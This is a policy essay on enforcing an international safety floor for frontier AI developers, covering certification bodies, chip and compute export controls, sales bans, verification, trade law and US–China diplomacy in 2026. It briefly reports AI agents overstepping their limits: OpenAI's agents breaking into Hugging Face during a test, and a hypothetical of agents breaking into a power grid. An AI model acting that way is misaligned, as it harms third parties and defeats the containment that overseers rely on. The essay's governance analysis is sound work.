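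Other parts would need legislation. California would have to shorten its reporting deadline, New York to protect whistleblowers, and the EU to bring more internal models under its law. China would have to add the most, because its binding rules include no comparable duties for models that a company doesn't release.

Governments have adopted parts of the fuller standard, such as the Illinois audit and the EU's fines, but none has adopted all of it. Its most burdensome requirement is the power to halt training. The Seoul companies accepted a voluntary version of that in 2024, before Anthropic concluded that it could not pause alone. Containing tests would be the easiest requirement to move from the fuller standard into the short one, because it is much less burdensome and addresses a danger that both California's law and China's Framework 3.0 already mention.

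## What would it take to enforce a floor on developers and states outside it?

National regulators would handle most enforcement of a minimum standard for AI, because a developer's own government can inspect its offices and stop its training. If that government stays out of the agreement, or joins but does little to enforce it, other countries could refuse the developer's products, withhold the chips it trains on, stop it from renting computing power abroad, or fine it. Most of these measures also harm the country that takes them, so an agreement has to give countries a reason to carry them out.

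### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would judge how well countries regulate AI, not whether each company or model is safe. It would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards.
2. Each government writes them into national law and sets up a regulator.
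3. The organisation checks the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards. A well-run airline therefore has a reason to want its government to supervise its competitors properly.

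Members might skip the trade bans, since each would lose trade by imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest eventually requiring countries to write the bans into law to keep their own certificates. Suppose a member does $100 billion of AI trade a year with other members and $10 billion with an uncertified country. If it would lose its certificate by trading with the outsider, it will give up the $10 billion to protect the $100 billion. But when a large member leaves, the certificate becomes less valuable to the remaining members, and they have less reason to keep the bans. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few important markets could set off a cascade of departures.

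The import ban would also be much harder to police than a ban on airlines. A car company might use an uncertified model to design one part, and a customs officer inspecting the car couldn't tell. A ban covering only the models and the services that run on them would be more practical.

Countries without the staff to regulate AI could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The proposal would, for example, require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. That training threshold is a hundredth of California's, and today it would cover many models that are far behind the frontier.

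### An agency that inspects data centres

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would check companies and data centres, remotely at first and perhaps later in person. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let members export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a similar rule for nuclear material.

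| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| What the body checks | National laws and regulators | Companies and data centres |
| Who might see developers' secrets | Mainly national regulators | International inspectors too |
| Main sanction | Loss of markets and AI inputs | Loss of advanced chips |
| Main weakness | A regulator can protect its own developers | Governments may refuse to admit inspectors |

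Trager and colleagues doubt that nuclear inspections are a good model for AI. Under the NPT, the IAEA verifies declarations only from countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss most frontier developers. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, partly because of fears of espionage. He also expects progress to be slow. The IAEA began work in 1957, but governments did not agree on its inspection model until the early 1970s.

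Governments would accept checks on their regulators more readily than foreign inspectors in their data centres. But the certificate would then depend on what each regulator chose to reveal. One compromise would be for national regulators to test the models while international inspectors counted the chips, since counting chips reveals much less about how a model works than testing it does.

### Refusing a model or fining its developer

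Any country with enough customers can make a developer meet conditions before it sells there. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to set such conditions together, requiring independent audits and testing before release. The European Commission can already order recalls of general-purpose models.

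Suppose a developer can earn an extra $1 billion by skipping two months of tests, and access to the countries enforcing the floor is worth $150 million a month to it. Those countries would have to exclude the developer for about seven months before it lost more than it gained. During that time, their own businesses would have to manage without the developer's model while competitors elsewhere kept using it.

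A sales ban is better at putting pressure on a developer than at protecting a country from the developer's model. Customers could evade the ban by disguising their location, buying through a reseller, or using a product that passes their requests to the banned model without disclosing it. These sales would not help the developer much if it still lost its large corporate customers. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one of these methods to work.

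Fines are cheaper for the country that imposes them, but they may be too small to deter violations. The EU can fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion at most $600 million, less than the $1 billion the developer in the example gained. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the maximum fine would deter only companies with revenue above about $67 billion. A developer with no assets in the EU might also refuse to pay, and the EU would then have to exclude it instead.

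A country can limit its own burden by relying on other regulators it trusts. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommended this for the bill, which Britain has since delayed. It also recommended a clause covering any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain, so that the government could still step in during an emergency.

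### Chips and rented computing

Withholding chips can stop a developer from training a dangerous model, but only a few countries could do this. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced AI chips each depend on a single company, and these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips improve so quickly that a country can't protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

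The United States already restricts chip exports, mainly to limit what China and other rivals can do with them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed some controls by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

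Companies that can't buy chips can rent them. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. Companies can also smuggle chips. A former OpenAI researcher claims that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from export to China.

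On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in 22 countries, including China and Russia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their operator starts providing such access. Operators that were already providing it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers data centres used to train models for restricted companies, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by paying someone else to do the training.

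The rule's limit for each data centre equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which California's law applies. To reach it in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips, which is the full allowance at 43 data centres. The rule adds together data centres that share work, so the company would have to hide the connections between them to stay under the limit.

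A developer evading the floor would probably hide its ownership. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. That may not be enough, because researchers posing as consultants easily found firms willing to set up anonymous companies.

The rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to say export controls did not cover computing services. Congress has not passed a bill that would clearly give the department the power to control those services.

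The department is also putting pressure on countries. It now requires a licence to export certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the shipments. According to The Vanguard USA, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. These measures resemble the penalties Trager and colleagues propose, except that one government decides who deserves them and its purpose is to keep computing power away from rivals.

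American officials could use the same licences to enforce safety duties, and an earlier rule came closer to that. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licensing system with limits for many countries and special authorisations for approved data centre operators. The government also considered which security requirements a buyer had accepted, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The government never enforced the system, and the November rule formally abolished it.

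### An order of enforcement for AI

The global minimum tax gives countries an order in which they can collect what others leave untaxed. An AI agreement could use a similar order:

1. The developer's home country requires the tests and safeguards, and stops training if the developer doesn't comply.
2. If the home country has no certified regulator, or misses a deadline to act, the country hosting the data centre cuts off the developer's computing until it complies.
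3. If neither acts, countries where the developer sells the model refuse it until it complies.

Suppose a company has its headquarters in country A, trains its models in B and sells them in C and D. If A has no AI law, B could demand to see how the company contains its tests before letting training continue. If B made no such demand for fear of losing the company's business, C and D could still bar the model from their markets. Each country would accept an adequate check by one earlier in this order, so the developer would not have to repeat it.

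| Country | What it can stop | What it gives up by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | Training, internal use and release | Some of its developer's lead |
| Host country | Training and use in its data centres | Income from the data centres |
| Country of sale | Local sales | Use of the model |

The last column shows the main difference from the tax, which pays the country that steps in.

Suppose ten countries buy the same model. Each gains 2 from using it and expects 3 in harm from its missing safeguards, mostly because criminals abroad can misuse it. A country that refuses alone loses 2 and avoids only 0.5 of the harm. If all ten refuse, the developer adds the safeguards, and every country soon gets a safer model. But each would prefer that the other nine refuse while it keeps using the model. The proposal to withdraw a country's certificate if it doesn't enforce the bans is meant to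 solve this problem. Countries could also let whoever carries out the missing tests charge the developer more than the tests cost, as long as the developer still had to pass them.

The order also depends on the home and host countries being different, but the leading American developers do much of their training in the United States. If the American government did nothing, the first two steps would both fail. Enforcement would then be left to the buyers, who would have to worry about retaliation, as European governments did over the minimum tax.

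Sales bans also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no product to ban. Buyers could partly make up for this by requiring, as a condition of sale, records showing that the developer contained its tests and secured its weights throughout training. This would influence a developer that planned to sell the model, but not one that kept its most capable model for its own research, and it couldn't undo a break-in.

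Lastly, a tax authority can calculate how much tax other countries have left uncollected, but countries could easily disagree about whether A's tests were good enough. Someone would therefore have to decide when B, C and D may act. Certification could settle this in advance, at least for countries with no working regulator.

### Published weights and military projects

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and a sales ban has little effect when people can download the model for free. Only the home and host countries can act before publication. Afterward, governments could still stop large cloud companies from running the model, but not someone with enough chips to run it themselves.

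In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and an average across general tests may not hold for a particular skill such as hacking. If the gap is still only months, a standard that covered only closed models would only briefly delay wide access to a dangerous capability.

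Caputo and colleagues suggest offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models. The offer should appeal to developers whose business customers want reassurance, but a developer that expected its model to fail would have no reason to apply. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open-weight models. Such a ban could keep the models out of American companies' products, but it would not stop individuals or foreign companies from copying the models.

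Trager and colleagues exclude AI systems built under a government's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence from their proposal, because they expect arms control to take longer. This makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could avoid the rules by moving a developer's riskiest work into a defence programme. Applying the civilian standard to any model that shares its weights with a commercial product would be a partial remedy.

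According to Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns military use of AI, so it would not limit how governments train AI.

### What inspectors could verify about a training run

Inspectors would probably find it easier to detect a large group of chips than to establish what the chips were doing.

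| Question | Possible evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips? | A registry of sales and transfers | Whether it would catch most smuggled chips |
| Where are they? | How quickly each chip answers a signal | Whether it resists determined tampering |
| How much work did they do? | Operating records and random checks | Whether inspectors can separate training from other work without seeing secrets |
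| Did they carry out the declared training run? | Saved copies of the unfinished model, with part of the training repeated | Whether this works at frontier scale |

Belfield argues that a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A chip's response time can help verify its location because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a coded signal within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than 750 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because network traffic may have delayed it.

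Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and its operator has removed or tampered with 5 percent of them, inspectors who check 60 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one affected chip. But this works only if they know the data centre exists.

A training run of 10^26 operations would be hard to hide today. The 32,000 chips needed to finish it in 90 days would draw about 45 megawatts if each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. But developers may learn to spread training over many small sites, and better algorithms will let them get the same result with fewer chips. Belfield concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if either happened.

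Even after perfect verification of a training run, someone would still have to test the resulting model.

### Whether trade law would allow it

Trager and colleagues conclude that WTO rules, if they apply to AI, would probably permit restrictions on AI products and chips. Countries may restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. Judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much the restriction limits trade, and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.

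A ban on every model from an uncertified country could fail on the last point, since the importing country might be able to test each model instead. The United States had a similar problem when it banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled against how the United States pursued it. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its own programme, and had refused even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The judges upheld the policy in 2001, after the United States had begun to accept different programmes that were comparably effective.

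An AI agreement would be legally safer if it accepted different laws that achieved the same result. It could also let a developer from an uncertified country qualify by passing the tests itself. That would reduce the pressure on the developer's government but be fairer to careful companies.

WTO rules also favour national requirements that follow international standards. A standard counts as international only if the body that sets it is open to all WTO members, so standards set by a club that excluded China would not qualify.

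Governments could instead invoke national security. WTO rules let a country take any action it "considers necessary" to protect its security in certain circumstances, such as a war or another emergency in international relations. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether those circumstances exist, but the United States rejects that view. The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can usually block the ruling by appealing. Governments are therefore likely to worry more about retaliation than about losing a case.

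### Competition law and protection for incumbents

Developers might try to enforce a standard among themselves while governments negotiate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny in the United States may deter developers from testing models together or sharing safety information. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines fourteen kinds of cooperation under EU law and suggests ways to reduce the conflicts it finds.

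The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. Agreeing to delay new models is riskier than sharing a method for testing them, because a delay takes something away from customers, even if the motive is safety. It would be riskier still for developers and chip suppliers to agree privately to cut off a competitor that failed their standard. A government order would largely avoid the problem, which is a good reason for governments to control the sanctions.

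A standard imposed by governments can still protect established companies from competition. A $1 million audit costs a developer with $20 billion in revenue 0.005 percent of that revenue and one with $20 million 5 percent, though compute thresholds exempt most companies that small. The greater danger is that a well-funded newcomer has to wait for approval under rules its competitors helped write.

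The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, limits industry's influence by giving environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. Trager and colleagues would include civil society and countries without frontier developers on the AI organisation's board. They also suggest that countries with the most advanced AI industries might need a greater say, because those countries may not join without it. Those countries could then use their votes to make it harder for others to catch up. Fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would give newcomers some protection.

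## Would the United States, China and other governments accept a floor?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding minimum standard for AI developers. The two countries have agreed to discuss AI risks and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. More than 20 other governments have asked for common safety standards, but most have no frontier developer to regulate.

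### Washington's preference for voluntary promises

Donald Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration has also urged other governments to limit regulation. On 2 September, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text that asks governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid setting up new regulators for it. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that every member, including China and Russia, backed the non-binding principles. G20 leaders will consider adopting them at their summit near Miami, which The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* lists for 14 and 15 December.

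The administration's main agreement with developers is the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of protection at length:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
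3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

These steps resemble several duties in a minimum standard, but no law requires the companies to take them. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one. The signatories did write that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

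The same administration has been willing to control a developer directly. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had got around a safeguard in one of them. The South African news site TechCentral reported that Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide. The company restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that followed no agreed procedure. The power to stop a release is one of the most burdensome parts of the fuller standard described earlier, and the American government has in effect already used it. The administration seems to object less to interfering with developers than to fixed rules, especially rules that foreign governments would help to write.

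### China's organisation and its suspicions

China objects less to regulation in principle. It already requires some public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, and it has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also names Brazil and Serbia, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

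WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xinhua's report mentions no tests, audits or other duties for developers. China appears to be the only founding member with developers near the frontier, and many of the others probably joined for help with the technology. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

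In the same speech, Xi called for humans to keep control of AI but opposed stretching the idea of national security in this field. He presumably had American chip controls in mind. Business Standard reported that, around the start of September, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety to assert control over the technology. The United States has given China some grounds for this suspicion by releasing its rule on remote access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. An agreement that relied mainly on withholding chips would look to Beijing much like the controls it already faces.

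Inspection is another obstacle. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its developers through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. But the United States can't regulate Chinese developers, which is the main reason it might want an agreement.

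### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, their governments published almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference between the texts is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term.

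*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel between the two countries or what each side would have to report. The channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that they had not ordered an attack. But the channel would do nothing to make the company contain its agents.

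The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA reported that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

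Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had changed since September, when he dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes."

None of this is a safety standard for developers. The closest the two governments have come is a plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent described before the summit. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Shared testing methods would at least give the two countries a common way to measure danger, which any later standard would need.

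### The governments asking for more

Other governments have gone further in two declarations. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes its demands. France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. The Canadian news site BetaKit lists the signatories, and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color describes their commitments.

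| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Notable absences | United States, China, Britain, France | United States, China, Google, Meta |
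| Developers | Should test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access | Will report known risks, help independent experts evaluate their models and be able to shut systems down |
| Governments | Should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents | Will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm |
| International body | UN members should explore one that could set standards and enable verification | Signatories will study a mechanism for cooperation |

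Fewer governments back the Paris Call, but its promises are more definite, and two of the leading American developers made them. Neither text is enforceable. Britain, Japan and Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but BetaKit does not list Britain or Japan among the signatories.

A government gives up little by signing such texts. Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye, as G20 members, endorsed the American advice against new AI regulators less than three weeks before they asked the UN's members to explore a new institution. The two positions can be reconciled, since an international body is not a national regulator, but it's hard to know which one these governments would defend under pressure. Kazakhstan signed the Call for Control and also helped to found WAICO.

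On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Türkiye's president also called for a common legal framework. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed duties for later. This approach worked for the ozone layer, but members of the UN climate convention of 1992 have never agreed on binding emission cuts for every country.

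Governments could pursue these ideas further in 2027, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States and Switzerland is due to host an international AI summit in Geneva. Britain could put common testing standards on the G20's agenda, but the group works by consensus, so the United States could still block them.

### A regulator that the developers would pay for

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms under government oversight. Developers would provide most of its funding, and independent experts would hold a majority on its board. TechCentral reported that companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective,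 every model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. If the tests became compulsory, they would pressure foreign developers much as the 1987 US-British agreement pressured foreign banks. But several Chinese developers publish their models' weights and could manage without American customers.

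Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to the voluntary stage. He argues that the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties. He is mostly right, although lenders, investors and foreign supervisors, rather than the two bodies, imposed most of those penalties.

The plan is no longer tied to government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They now hope to launch the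 body themselves by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

FINRA is effective because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm that loses its membership can lose its business. Without a similar law, a developer could leave a private AI body and go on selling its models.

### Starting without the leading powers

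Sceptics argue that a minimum standard without the United States and China would be ineffective, because it would leave out most of the developers it was meant for. Supporters reply that those developers want customers everywhere, so a bloc of other large markets could set conditions for selling there.

The bloc could build on the enforceable duties that the EU already has for general-purpose models. If Canada, Australia and Singapore adopted the same tests, a developer could satisfy all of them at once, and would lose several markets if it refused. But a sales ban would not cover models that a company kept for its own use. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over the minimum tax. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. If he enforced that, other countries would have fewer data centres to shut off.

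A bloc could therefore begin a standard but not complete it. Starting would still be useful, because someone has to train auditors and find out which tests work. The United States and China could also later adopt methods that others had tried.

### Too early or too weak

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters at the G20 meeting in September that AI was still in its "formative stages". He advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" instead of hypothetical harm. This is a reasonable objection to setting numerical limits on capability now, since nobody can yet measure capability reliably, but a poor objection to rules on containing tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so a duty to isolate such agents doesn't depend on any forecast.

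Other critics think a minimum standard would do too little. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. People who hold this view fear that no known test could show a superintelligent system to be safe, so a company could pass every audit and still cause a disaster. A minimum standard might then make matters worse by reassuring the public.

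A halt would be simpler to inspect than a safety standard, because inspectors would only have to find out whether a large training run was taking place, not judge whether its safeguards were good enough. But it would require far more of the United States and China than the standards they have so far declined to accept. It would also delay benefits from AI and reduce the leading country's advantage. Balakrishnan told the UN that it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

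Governments can act before they settle this dispute. A registry of chips, agreed danger limits and the legal power to stop a training run would help enforce a minimum standard, and a halt would also require them.

### Who writes the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to the largest companies writing the rules, but not to rules themselves, and Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later. Smaller developers also complained after the White House discussed frontier rules with the largest ones in August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

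Exempting start-ups, as Hassabis suggests, doesn't fully answer this, because a company that grows towards the frontier eventually loses the exemption. Countries that buy AI but don't build it have a similar complaint. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's proposal gives African governments no say over which models reach their markets. Seats on the board for smaller developers and buyer countries would help.

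But having no fixed rules can also favour large companies. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department for two weeks while two of its main products were switched off. A small developer might not have survived that long.

### What has made leading powers agree

A country that expects to win a race has less reason to accept limits on it. Suppose American officials think that staying ahead in AI is worth $1 trillion, and that a minimum standard would lower their chance of staying ahead by 10 percentage points. The standard's expected cost to them is $100 billion. If they think a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, they should accept the standard only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Officials who consider the warnings a hoax will think the standard lowers the risk by much less.

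A frightening accident can change that estimate quickly, and Chatham House expects lasting AI rules to emerge only in response to a crisis. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and that August signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and the Soviet Union did not accept regular American inspectors at its missile sites until a treaty signed in 1987. By that precedent, the United States and China would probably start with duties they can check without seeing inside each other's models.

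Fear alone does not produce strict rules, since even Chernobyl led only to a treaty with general duties. Domestic law has also been a strong motive for international standards, as it was for the Basel accord after Congress demanded that American banks hold more capital. American AI developers could likewise come to want an international standard, because the heavier their duties under American law, the more they would gain from one that also bound Chinese developers.

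A president's agreement may not be enough to keep the United States committed to a floor. Joe Biden's administration accepted the global minimum tax, but Congress never adopted it, and a promise that Trump makes to Xi could be just as short-lived unless Congress writes it into law.
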